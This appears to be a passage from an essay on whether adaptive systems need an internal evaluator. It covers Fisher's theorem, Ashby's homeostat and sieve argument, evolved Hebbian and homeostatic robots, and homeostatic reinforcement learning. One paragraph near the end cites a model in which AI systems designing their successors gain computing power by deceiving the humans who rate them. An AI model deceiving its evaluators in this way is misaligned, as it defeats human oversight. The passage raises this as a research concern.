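defectors: 1 + 0.3p

Defectors' fitness is always 0.1 higher than cooperators', so defectors spread. As they do, the population's average fitness falls, because it equals 1 + 0.2p, where p is the cooperators' share. Defectors grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about a hundred generations, nearly as fast as the useful variant did, and average fitness drops from about 1.2 to about 1. The geneticist Sewall Wright recognised that selection can lower average fitness when fitness depends on how common each type is, as *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* recounts.

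Fisher's theorem still holds in the example because it covers only part of the change in average fitness. With equal numbers of each type, the shift toward the fitter type by itself adds 0.0025/1.1, or about 0.0023, to the average. But the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 47.7 per cent, so every animal receives less help and loses about 0.0068. Average fitness therefore falls by about 0.0045. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* states that the theorem gives the change in average fitness that comes from changing gene frequencies while the average effect of each gene stays constant. *The purpose of adaptation* credits George Price with establishing that the theorem is sound on this reading, and notes that he was disappointed that it covered no more than this. Fisher classed the remaining change as "deterioration of the environment", and the environment here is the behaviour of the other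 animals.

Wright used the theorem to describe populations climbing a hill of average fitness. Fisher objected, and according to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) even denied having written about average fitness. He expected gains from selection and losses from a worsening environment to roughly cancel, and *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes his view that changes in other species probably matter more than changes in climate. Population geneticists still argue about how much they can learn about biology from the theorem. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) offers a more modest version, in which variance in fitness guarantees change but not progress.

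Mutation creates another exception. Harris describes a "survival of the flattest", in which a broad, low peak of fitness beats a tall, narrow one because the offspring of types on the narrow peak mutate off it. For a peak of height f_max, the long-run growth rate is

f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in which genes can vary and ν is the squared ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. Take two dimensions and a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation. Its growth rate is about 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide manages 0.90 and wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. It resembles Ashby's argument about sturdy settings, since in both cases the winner is whatever best withstands random change.

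Price's equation gives the further condition needed for selection to improve something other than reproduction. Selection changes the population's average of any measurable trait z by the covariance between z and relative fitness, f/⟨f⟩. For instance, selection increases running speed only while faster animals leave more young, and mutation or a changing environment may still undo the gain.

### Choosing the sieve

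Between 1947 and 1962 Ashby returned several times to the question of how much of what a machine does is due to its designer. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) challenged the common view that a fully determinate machine cannot reorganise itself. By a machine's organisation he meant the rule that takes each state to the next. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's summary in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby's answer was that the organisation can appear to change if some variables stay constant for a time and then jump. The homeostat's uniselectors behave this way, and an observer who watches both them and the magnets sees a single rule throughout.

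In 1952 Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, his broader question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Those who infer God's existence from the design of living things assume that it can't. Ashby thought it could if the designer let it use information from its own experience. The machine's real designer would then be the person together with the environment.

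Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in the same chapter, answers the relocation argument more directly. A critic says that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. Ashby replies that a gardener who picks a sieve has picked the tool that will separate the stones from the soil, but hasn't separated them. He also measures the difference in bits. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to ring makes a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, although both have selected the same plumber.

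Generating possibilities is easy. Ashby calculates that if we read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with all the false equations of the same length. Keeping the right one is harder, so he proposes connecting the problem to a device that can come to rest only when certain conditions hold. For a social problem, the conditions might be fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The whole system can then settle only in a state that meets these conditions.

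The relocation argument is partly right, since the figure of 100,000 and the homeostat's 45 degrees both come from the designer. But choosing a standard is a different job from applying it to particular cases. The relays applied it while the homeostat ran, and Ashby never examined the settings one by one. The evaluating therefore stays inside the homeostat, and only the choice of standard lies outside. The argument fits Watt's governor better, because an engineer who adjusts the linkage until the mill runs at the right speed is making a comparison that no part of the governor makes.

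Ashby went further in his 1962 paper and claimed that every machine selects. In a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he argued that most states of a system are not equilibria, so a system moving to equilibrium abandons many states and keeps a few. Shalizi corrects the premise by pointing out that some chaotic systems that conserve energy wander over nearly all the states open to them and never settle. An idealised gas, whose molecules bounce forever without friction, behaves roughly like this. Even a system that does settle has selected only what lasts, as a marble does when it comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. In the same paper, Ashby denied that any organisation is absolutely good, since one that is good by one criterion may be bad by another.

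In the 1962 paper, Ashby also appears to endorse the relocation argument. He states that no machine can be self-organising in the sense of changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one (quoted in Berrisford, 2017, *More on self-organisation varieties*). He reasons from his definition of organisation. If a machine's rule depends on its own state, the complete rule was fixed all along. If something outside alters the rule, the machine hasn't altered itself, and if we count that outside thing as part of the machine, the larger machine's rule is also fixed.

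Ashby's reasoning requires only that something outside the machine acts on it, and that action could be random. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper compares the homeostat's random resetting to mutation for this reason. Ashby's reasoning therefore doesn't support Berrisford's inference that making a system better requires a higher system with a sense of better and worse. It also applies to a machine with a built-in evaluator, whose complete rule is just as fixed, so it doesn't settle whether an evaluator is necessary.

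### Networks that never see their score

With trained networks there is no doubt about what the outer loop contains, because researchers write it. In 2020 Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved networks whose connections kept changing as they ran. The changes were Hebbian, which means that each depended only on the activity of the two neurons that the connection joined. In a common form of the rule, the strength of a connection changes by

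Δw = η (a xⱼ xᵢ + b xⱼ + c xᵢ + d)

where xⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron and xᵢ that of the receiving one. Each connection has its own values of a, b, c, d and η, which stay fixed for the network's lifetime. No term stands for reward. As *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) describes it, Najarro and Risi gave the networks random starting connections and evolved the rules to improve a four-legged robot's walking and its recovery from damage. The score selected the rules, but the running network never received it.

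*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) tested successors of these networks on simulated bodies. Each generation contained 128 candidate sets of rules, the best tenth survived, and most runs lasted 1,000 generations. A run of that length therefore scored about 128,000 candidates before it produced a network that no longer needed a score. In some versions the researchers rescaled the connections after every update to stop them from growing without limit. In the last version they also updated the connections less often, using neural activity averaged over ten steps. For comparison, they evolved networks with fixed connections and trained larger ones with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a network according to its rewards.

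| Network | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections, evolved | 3,169 | 4,186 | 4,311 |
| Hebbian, no rescaling | 3,370 | 2,466 | 3,033 |
| Hebbian, rescaled | 6,385 | 3,713 | 4,533 |
| Hebbian, rescaled, slower and averaged | 7,394 | 4,100 | 4,047 |
| Larger network, PPO | 9,645 | 4,069 | 7,948 |

On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the best Hebbian networks scored more than twice as much as those with fixed connections. The Hebbian networks had no clear advantage on the other two bodies.

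A high score doesn't show that the changing connections are a form of learning. When the network updated its connections at every step, they never settled, and oscillated at the same frequencies as the robot's movements. Stopping the updates sharply reduced the robot's reward, so these changes seem to be part of how it runs. In the slower version with averaging, the connections jumped at the start and then barely moved, and stopping the updates had little effect. That looks more like learning, because the network went from random connections to a working set and kept it.

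For these networks, the evaluating did move to evolution. If the researchers had rewarded running backwards, evolution would have selected different rules. But the evaluator acted only during training, so changing the scoring program afterwards has no effect on a network that is already running.

*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) puts reward back into the running network by multiplying each Hebbian change by the current reward, and describes learning without it as "chaotic self-organisation". That phrase overstates the disorder in a network whose connections settle. But when the task changes and a network's other inputs look the same, the network needs a reward to detect the change and respond.

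Training can also build a controller into the network. In *AutoHebb* (2026), the outer loop sets the fixed weights, including those of a control subnetwork, according to performance. The changeable weights start each episode at zero, and the control subnetwork's signal governs how they change. That signal is an explicit evaluator only if training has made it represent how well the network is doing. An outer loop can thus give a system its own evaluator, as evolution arguably did for *E. coli*, or remove the need for one.

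### Function from history, function from organisation

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about where an organism's norms come from. On Ruth Millikan's selected-function account, as Barandiaran and Egbert present it, norms come from evolutionary history. A heart ought to pump because evolution selected hearts for pumping, and a heart that no longer pumps is broken even if it is the only heart left. The organisational account, which Barandiaran and Egbert favour, derives the norm from what a living system needs now to keep itself going. In their view, evolution selected the heart because it already served a function in an organism.

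The accounts disagree about a bacterium that a chemist assembles as an exact copy of a natural one. It has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account none of its parts has a function yet, and nothing in it can malfunction. On the organisational account, it needs food as much as the natural bacterium does. The organisational account has more trouble explaining the honeybee's barbed sting, which stays behind when the bee stings a mammal and usually kills the bee. Selection explains why the sting works that way, since the colony benefits. To explain it by organisation, one must treat the colony as the self-maintaining living system.

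The selected-function and organisational accounts also differ on the walking robots. Under the selected-function account, a robot that evolved to run and now falls over is malfunctioning. Under the organisational account, it has no norms of its own, because it doesn't need to run to continue existing. Barandiaran and Egbert call an artefact's norms derived, since they come from a designer or user. The same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another.

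Neither account puts an evaluator at the origin of the norm, which is what matters for the relocation argument. Millikan's account traces the norm to a history of births and deaths, and the other traces it to a set of conditions for staying alive, like the protocell's threshold. Millikan's account does move the standard to the past, but it attributes the standard to natural selection, which doesn't judge anything.

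### Does there have to be an evaluator somewhere?

Ashby set the homeostat's limits, and he could certainly evaluate, but brains like his evolved without anyone evaluating them. So it is false as a general principle that there must be an evaluator somewhere. Improvement does need variants of some kind and a process that keeps or multiplies them unequally, in a way that depends on the standard. Natural selection is such a process, with reproduction as the standard, and it works without representing that standard.

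Unlike evolution's standard, a standard that we choose often needs an evaluator to connect it to what survives, as in the robot experiments. Choosing a standard takes someone with a purpose, but a physical arrangement can sometimes apply it. Suppose a microbiologist grows bacteria in an antibiotic and raises the dose a little every week. The bacteria become more resistant, as the microbiologist intended, yet nobody has to measure how resistant any bacterium is, because the antibiotic works like Ashby's sieve.

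The relocation argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about what we credit when a system without an evaluator adapts well. We should ask what selected its rules and how many failures that took. But the argument barely helps us decide whether the system needs an evaluator inside it. Outer loops have produced homeostats with triggers, bacteria with graded signals, and networks with no reward term, and each can work in conditions like those that shaped it. However, an outer loop can't respond to what happens to one individual today. Evolution can make later animals avoid a new poison if some of them vary in the right way, but the animal that has just swallowed it has only the rules it inherited.

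Where the outer loop does use an evaluator, it passes on the evaluator's mistakes. Harris models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which systems receive computing power. If deceiving the humans raises a system's rating above what its real ability would earn, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement.

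## What have machines without a task score achieved in experiments?

In the early 1960s the psychologist J. G. Taylor studied people who adapted to spectacles that distorted their vision, and used Ashby's theory to explain how they did it. Evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for such spectacles, so people had to adapt within their own lifetimes. Researchers have since built robots and simulations to see how much a machine can adapt in this way without a **task score**, a rating of how well it does the job its builders care about.

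### Swapping a robot's eyes

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo (2000) simulated robots that steer toward lamps. Each robot has a light sensor on either side and a small neural network that links the sensors to the motors. Each neuron has an acceptable range of activity, and its connections change only while its activity is outside that range. Real neurons similarly strengthen or weaken their inputs to keep their firing rates within bounds.

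An evolutionary algorithm designed the networks, favouring robots that reached one lamp after another and kept their neurons in range. It tested them only with normal sensors. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, so that a lamp on one side registered on the other. The robots could no longer find the lamps. In most cases this drove neurons out of range, and the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lamps again. They also recovered when Di Paolo drastically altered the strength of their sensors or motors.

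While a robot was running, no part of it rated its progress toward a lamp. It could detect only whether its own neurons were too active or too quiet, so it could start to recover only if losing its way also happened to push its neurons out of range. Ashby had described the same weakness in animals that have no defence against a tasteless poison.

A later version of the model shows what a neuron's signal contains. In Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, the connection from neuron i to neuron j changes at the rate

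Δw = η zᵢ p(zⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two firing rates and η is a learning rate that evolution sets for each connection. The function p is zero while the receiving neuron is in range, positive when it fires too little and negative when it fires too much. An overactive neuron therefore weakens all its inputs until its activity falls. The homeostat's switches would have tried a random setting instead.

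p meets all three conditions for an explicit evaluator. It represents how far a neuron's activity is from the acceptable range, the connections change according to it, and a programmer could change the limits of that range without altering anything else. It is also a graded signal, since both its sign and its size matter, though it is always zero inside the range. But each p measures only one neuron's activity, and none measures anything about lamps.

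### Stable neurons and useless behaviour

Many networks could keep their neurons moderately active while the robot drove in circles. Stable neurons were linked to finding lamps because robots scored highly during evolution only if they managed both. Evolution did not include tests with swapped sensors, and after a swap the connections stop changing as soon as the neurons are back in range, whether or not the robot is finding lamps. Iizuka and Di Paolo therefore wrote that the new connections would restore the behaviour "very likely, though not necessarily".

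Biologists face the same gap, because a working neural circuit often needs more than a reasonable average level of activity (Stolting and Beer, 2025, *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*). For example, the neurons in a circuit that controls breathing must fire in the right order. Another difficulty is that when a robot has no lamp in view, a network of this kind receives no input and typically settles into a constant state. If that state is within range, nothing prompts the robot to start searching. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*, changed the model so that the connections would keep changing under these conditions.

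The 2007 study was designed to model preference, and it produced a clearer example of the gap. The simulated robot had ten neurons and faced two kinds of lamp, A and B. Each internal neuron had two acceptable ranges of firing rate, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85, one for each kind of lamp. In every generation, the evolutionary algorithm scored 60 candidates by how well they approached the target lamp, multiplied by how consistently their neurons stayed in the range for that lamp. When both lamps were present, one flickered and the robot had to go to the steady one.

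Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed only one successful robot because such robots were hard to evolve. After evolution, the researchers made both lamps steady, so that nothing marked either as the target, and presented a hundred pairs in a row. The robot settled on one lamp of each pair and changed its preference only four times. As a control, they repeated the sequence but froze the robot's connections after the 20th or 50th pair, and the robot kept its current preference for the rest of the test.

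This robot chose consistently between two lamps without a component to evaluate the options, and its makers had deliberately avoided giving it a module labelled "motivation". Its preference lay in which range its neurons occupied and in the connections that kept them there.

In two further tests, the experimenters changed the lamps while the robot was on its way to lamp A. In the first, they removed A and left B where it was. For most removal times, the robot did not go to B, although it had evolved under selection for approaching any lamp that appeared alone. In the second, they removed B and put A in its place, and the robot went to A. The light came from the same place at the same strength in both tests, so the difference in behavior came from within the robot.

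The robot was now failing by the score that had shaped it, because of the same persistence that had made its choices consistent. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits can have an identity of their own beyond that of the organism. If they can, a process that preserves a habit may meet the habit's standard without meeting the robot's.

### Both ways round

Taylor also had someone wear the distorting spectacles on and off. Santos, Husbands and Froese modelled this in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), using a simulated robot controlled by only three neurons. They swapped its sensors, or swapped them back, every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. As in Di Paolo's model, connections changed only when a neuron's activity left its range.

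In 10,000 runs, the best evolved robot did well throughout with normal sensors. When its sensors were first swapped, it kept turning and got only slightly closer to the lamp. Its performance with swapped sensors rose steadily over the first 10,000 seconds, and it eventually reached the lamp with either sensor arrangement. By then its neurons stayed in range when the sensors were switched, so it no longer relearned each time but used one set of connections for both conditions.

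This robot improved gradually and kept what it had learned, two things Ashby had worried the homeostat did not do. Its behaviour began to improve well before its neurons were back in range, because their activity was already moving toward the limits. A trigger would not have detected this progress, because its signal would have stayed the same until the neurons were back in range.

The three neurons were also fully connected, and Ashby expected new adaptations to destroy old ones in that kind of system. The old behaviour survived, though the activity behind it changed. In the adapted network, activity is always drawn toward a point that moves as the robot moves. This point passes through four areas in one order with normal sensors and in the reverse order with swapped sensors. Santos and colleagues offer this as evidence that one network can hold several behaviours without a separate part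 for each, although three neurons and two mirror-image conditions are a mild test.

It is harder to say how far the robot learned for itself, because the researchers had selected for its gradual improvement. Unlike Di Paolo's robots, which never met swapped sensors during evolution, these robots evolved with the swaps. The scoring rewarded them for *failing* with swapped sensors in the first half of life and succeeding in the second. The running robot still had no task score, but its rules for changing connections came from an outer loop that scored robots on this same problem.

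### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby had speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek bright light. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, built one as a physical robot with two motors and four photocells, which had to stay near a single lamp. A separate homeostat unit, simulated on board, drove each motor. The units were not directly connected, so each could affect the other only by moving the robot and changing the light that reached the photocells.

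The robot used the photocells to calculate the direction of the lamp and the overall brightness. If the brightness fell below a minimum, or a motor unit ran to its limit, the robot replaced its adjustable connection strengths with random ones. It checked for either condition every three seconds and recorded a setting as stable if the setting lasted twenty checks, or one minute.

The robot found many stable settings, and many of them made it spin on the spot. Spinning keeps the brightness constant, so it satisfies the limits. Battle was more interested in a setting that made the robot drive backward around the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds. In 30 seconds of recorded data, the brightness never fell below the minimum.

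Battle preferred circling to spinning, but the robot's evaluators are triggers and could not rank one above the other. If the robot had found spinning first, nothing would have made it search further.

Battle describes one orbit in detail but gives no success rate, and did not compare the robot with one that chose its settings another way. The experiment was meant to show that an arrangement of units that worked in simulation would also work in hardware, and one orbit is enough to show that. The robot also had help that the original homeostat lacked. If it hit the lamp, it backed away for a second, and if it strayed too far, a separate routine returned it to a set distance and direction. In both cases it then switched to a new random setting, so it could try again after every failure.

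The simulation that preceded the robot tested Ashby's worry about large systems. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) found that adding units lengthened the time to reach equilibrium and that removing internal connections shortened it. Ashby's waiting times predict both effects. In a web demonstration, *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat* (2014), visitors can switch the simulated robot's eyes around after it settles and see whether it settles again.

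### Coordinated movement without a goal

Every machine described so far acted to stay within certain limits. In 2015 Ralf Der and Georg Martius published differential extrinsic plasticity, a learning rule with no such limits. A single layer of connections turns a robot's joint-position readings into motor commands, and the rule changes these connections while the robot moves.

Their follow-up, *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* (2017), begins with a simple model of how the body responds to a command:

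x′ = A y + ξ

Here y is the motor command, x′ is the sensor reading one step (a hundredth of a second) later, A describes the body's response and ξ is the model's error. If M is the inverse of A, then M x′ is the command that would have produced the reading by itself. The idea is to bring the controller toward

y = M x′.

For a single joint with A equal to 2, a command of 0.3 should give a reading of 0.6. If someone pushes the leg and the reading is 0.8, the leg has moved as if the command had been 0.4, since M is ½. The robot cannot predict this reading, but it can adjust its connections afterwards to command a larger movement in similar circumstances, which continues the movement the push began. If a table leg had blocked the joint instead, the robot would have adjusted its connections to command a smaller movement.

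*Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control* (2022) explains that the full rule compares how fast the commands actually changed with how fast they would have had to change to produce the observed movement without outside influence. An inverse model estimates the second rate. The difference between the two rates shows what the environment contributed, and the rule uses this difference to alter the connections.

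A motionless robot would satisfy y = M x′, so the method also makes rest unstable. Small movements then grow if the controller can pick up the body's response to them. A leg that swings easily at a certain rhythm tends to end up swinging at that rhythm. According to the 2022 paper, the rule produces many natural-looking behaviours that respond to the surroundings.

The difference between the two rates is not an evaluator, although other parts of the system use it and an engineer could alter it separately, for instance by reversing a sign in the inverse model. It represents how much the world affected the movement, which is neither good nor bad. In this respect it resembles the arms of Watt's governor. The robot belongs on the lowest step of the scale because it has no separate part that rates how it is doing.

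The movement may become more coordinated, which could count as an improvement if the measure is how regularly the joints move together. By most other standards, it is neither better nor worse. A robot lying on its back and waving its legs in perfect rhythm is as coordinated as one that walks across the room. The built-in criterion roughly favors movements the body readily continues, whether or not they are useful.

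Der and Martius's rule is more valuable as a source of variety. A robot with many joints could twitch at random for a very long time before it produced anything like a step, whereas the rule produces organised movements from the start. If someone wanted the robot to walk, a selection process could choose among these movements, but it would need its own standard for choosing.

### Ran's stress variable

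In *Learning Beyond Optimization*, Ran (2026) asks how a system without a task score could decide when to restructure itself. Such a system may be making no progress because it has not explored enough, or because its current structure makes progress impossible. The results look the same in both cases, so Ran proposes that the system assess how its own activity unfolds.

The general framework has three equations:

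dx/dt = −∇V(x; θ) + noise

dθ/dt = m g(x, θ)

dZ/dt = Φ + Ψ − γZ

The fast state x moves like a marble in a shaken landscape V, whose shape depends on the slow structure θ. The function g sets the direction in which θ changes, and m switches that change on or off. The **stress** Z rises with Φ, a measure of how unhealthy the recent activity looks, and with Ψ, a penalty for restructuring, and it decays at a rate set by γ. In the simplest version, m is 1 when Z is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

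Ran suggests three signs of poor health. *Freezing* means the state hardly moves. Its measure approaches 1 as the spread of recent states shrinks to zero. *Non-ergodicity* means the state visits only some of the places it could reach. Ran measures this by comparing the places visited with an even spread. *Irreversibility* means the system slides into states it cannot return from, so a recording of its path would look very different played backward.

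The simulation implements only part of this. It leaves out irreversibility and detects freezing by checking whether the network is moving slowly compared with its own recent past. It replaces non-ergodicity with a check of whether the network's average state over a recent window is close to zero, which Ran takes as a sign that no stable pattern has formed. This substitution is questionable because a network that spread its time evenly around zero would do well by the original measure and badly by its replacement.

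The simulated network multiplies these two signs to get a number for "badness", adds the charges for restructuring, and updates stress at each step:

Z(t+1) = (1 − λ) Z(t) + λ B(t)

where B is total badness, between 0 and 1. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. Ten steps at the maximum badness raise Z from zero to only about 0.1, but a hundred steps at 0.8 take it just past the threshold. Brief trouble passes without consequence, and lasting trouble leads to restructuring.

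When Z crosses the threshold, the network starts an episode in which it shifts its connections toward a pattern calculated from the correlations in its recent activity. An episode normally lasts a fixed number of steps, but the network checks Z soon after the start and stops early if Z is still high and has not fallen enough. It may then start a shorter one. The connections do not change between episodes.

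Stress and badness build up, peak around the start of each episode and decline over the next few hundred steps. As a control, Ran let the connections change at every step and kept everything else the same. Stress did not grow without limit in that version either, but the connections drifted continuously, with no long periods of stability. Ran does not report how many runs either result is based on.

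The repeated peaks and declines in stress are weaker evidence of reproducible learning events than Ran argues. An episode normally begins when stress has just passed a threshold, so stress starts high, and a fluctuating quantity tends to be lower some time after a high. Ran's control lined up the records at arbitrary moments, when there was no reason to expect a peak. A better control would let the threshold trigger episodes that change nothing, and test whether stress falls just as fast. Some of the decline is also automatic, because restructuring itself adds to badness until the episode ends.

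The other results also owe much to the design. The connections are stable between episodes because the program does not let them change then. The network compares its speed with its own recent speed, so if it stayed slow for long enough, it would stop counting as slow. Stress would then fall although nothing had improved, much as the signal in *E. coli* returns to its usual level in a thin broth. So Z cannot show whether the network is healthier than it was ten episodes ago.

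Z is nevertheless an explicit evaluator. It represents how well the network is doing by Ran's criteria, and the restructuring mechanism responds to it. If a programmer held Z at zero and changed nothing else, the network would never restructure. With only the threshold, Z would be a trigger, but the early check compares two values of Z, so the network uses it as a graded signal. Z is not a judge of options, because the network calculates one new pattern and never rates alternatives.

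Ran criticises other methods for replacing the task score with another single number to optimise, such as prediction error, which reformulates the objective without eliminating it. But Z is also a single number. No part of the network searches for the connections that would lower Z the most, which is a real difference, but the network does abandon changes that fail to lower Z.

The criteria are also open to doubt. A program searching for a proof will stop moving once it has found one, so stillness may be a sign of success. Ashby considered a system adapted if it had come to rest within its limits, while Ran holds that a system at rest may be stuck. An observer cannot tell from the movement alone which of them is right in a given case, because that depends on what the system was supposed to do.

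### No task score, but usually an evaluator

A task score measures how well a machine does the job someone wants done. An evaluator is any measure the machine uses to guide its own changes, and it can track something other than that job, such as a neuron's firing rate. A machine can therefore have an evaluator without having a task score, as most of the machines in this section do.

| Machine | What it registers about its own condition | Strength of evaluator | Result |
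|---|---|---|---|
| Light-seeking robots with swapped sensors | How far each neuron is outside its range | Graded signal for each neuron | Recovery |
| Robot with two kinds of lamp | The same | Graded signal for each neuron | A lasting preference that occasionally changes |
| Mobile homeostat | Whether brightness or a motor unit is out of limits | Trigger | Search until a setting is acceptable |
| Robots with Der and Martius's rule | What the environment added to its movement | No separate part | Exploration |
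| Stress-gated network | Stagnation without a stable pattern | Graded signal | Repeated restructuring |

The experiments in this table give little support to the claim that a system can improve without any evaluator. Only Der and Martius's robots change themselves without one, and it is hard to say what they get better at. The evolved robots did improve at a specific task, finding lamps, but each had an evaluator for every neuron, and an outer loop with a task score had linked those evaluators to the task.

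Recovery is also a limited kind of improvement. A robot that learns to find lamps again after a swap has regained an ability that evolution gave it, and it stops changing once its neurons are in range. To improve cumulatively, a machine would have to keep adding abilities, or keep getting better at one, beyond its starting level. Santos and colleagues came closest, because their robot could cope with one condition at the start and two by the end, but they did not try a third.

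## What does an explicit evaluator make possible?

A system cannot use limits to rank the settings that satisfy them, but a designer can replace the limits with a graded score and let the system learn from it. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The programmer normally decides what counts as reward, but an animal has no programmer, so its rewards must come from somewhere else.

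### Turning viability into a score

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal value. The **drive** D is the distance between the body's state and the set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

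r = D(before) − D(after)

If temperature is the only variable and its set point is 37 degrees, someone at 34 degrees has a drive of 3. A warm room that brings them to 36 lowers the drive to 1, so the reward is 2. If someone at 37 goes into a room that warms them to 39, the reward is −2. Ashby's relay, with limits at 32 and 42, would stay open at all of these temperatures, so its state would not distinguish between them.

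With several needs, the drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the present value of a quantity and hᵢ* its set point. Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation. Warming from 34 to 35 then earns 9 − 4 = 5, but warming from 36 to 37 earns only 1, which fits the finding that hungrier rats work harder for food. The square also favours caution, because ten days at a deviation of 1 add up to 10, and a single day at a deviation of 10 adds up to 100.

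An animal can have an explicit evaluator of this kind only if the reward can change while the body's condition stays the same, and experiments suggest that it can. In a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, although both routes quench thirst equally well. Animals also seek out saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive, and rewards eating according to that estimate.

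An estimate can be wrong. One model represents very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward. If the drive is squared and each portion restores K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With K = 1 and T = 4, the animal keeps eating until it is two units above its original set point.

Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, proposes an agent that would regulate itself without an explicit reward signal. Its memory would store sequences of events, and those that helped the agent more would leave a stronger imprint. But something must strengthen the imprint after a helpful sequence, and if that is a separate signal, the agent has an evaluator. Kelkar leaves the implementation open, so it is unclear whether the agent would have one.

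### Why early recovery scores higher

Suppose a body starts three degrees too cold and can return to its set point by two routes. The table shows the drive at each step, measured as the distance from the set point instead of the square of that distance.

| Route | Drive | Rewards | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Detour | 3, 5, 2, 0 | −2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2.32 |

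The plain totals are equal because every drive except the first and last cancels in the sum (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃), leaving D₀ − D₃. An agent that maximised the plain total would therefore be indifferent between warming up at once and nearly freezing first.

Discounting breaks the tie. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 (0.9 in the table). The drives no longer cancel completely, and for a route that ends at the set point the discounted total is

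D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

For the detour this is 3 − 0.1 × 6.8, or 2.32. The starting drive D₀ is the same for both routes, so the route with more discounted reward also has less discounted deviation. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) extends the formula to routes that end away from the set point and shows that no route can earn more than D₀.

Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals prefer to get rewards sooner. The explanation depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. If the brain penalised the drive itself at every step, the total penalty would be 1 for the direct route and 7 for the detour, so early recovery would be better even without discounting.

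In their model the body also stays as it is unless the agent acts, so an agent that reaches the set point can rest there for ever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the body drift continuously, as it does when food runs down, and proved that the equivalence survives. If V is the discounted reward still to come, d the present drive and J the discounted drive still to come, then

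V = d + ln(γ) J

Since ln(γ) is negative and the agent cannot alter its present drive, the behaviour that maximises V is the behaviour that minimises J.

### The critic

Reward tells a learner how the last step went, and the consequences that matter may come much later. A **critic** is a part that predicts the discounted reward to come from a given state. After each step, it compares its old prediction with what has happened since:

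δ = r + γ V̂(new state) − V̂(old state)

Here V̂ is the critic's prediction and δ is the prediction error. If δ is positive, the step went better than predicted, so the critic raises its prediction for the previous state and the system becomes more likely to repeat the action. Each state thus takes on some of the value of the states that follow it, and over many repetitions a warning acquires the value of the event it signals.

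Suppose a bell always rings two steps before a blast of cold air that lowers body temperature by two degrees, and the body recovers one step later. Shivering at the bell raises the temperature by one degree, so the cold leaves the body only one degree below normal. With a squared drive and γ = 0.9, the two responses compare as follows.

| Response to the bell | Drive | Immediate reward | Critic's value for the next state | Discounted total |
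|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.36 |
| Shiver | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.19 |

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated agent that learned to shiver at the sound of a bell. Shivering reduced its immediate reward, because it disturbed a body that was at its set point, but the critic predicted enough future reward to outweigh the loss. Animals show something similar. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, but when the same cue preceded every injection, the drop shrank over eight days until it disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

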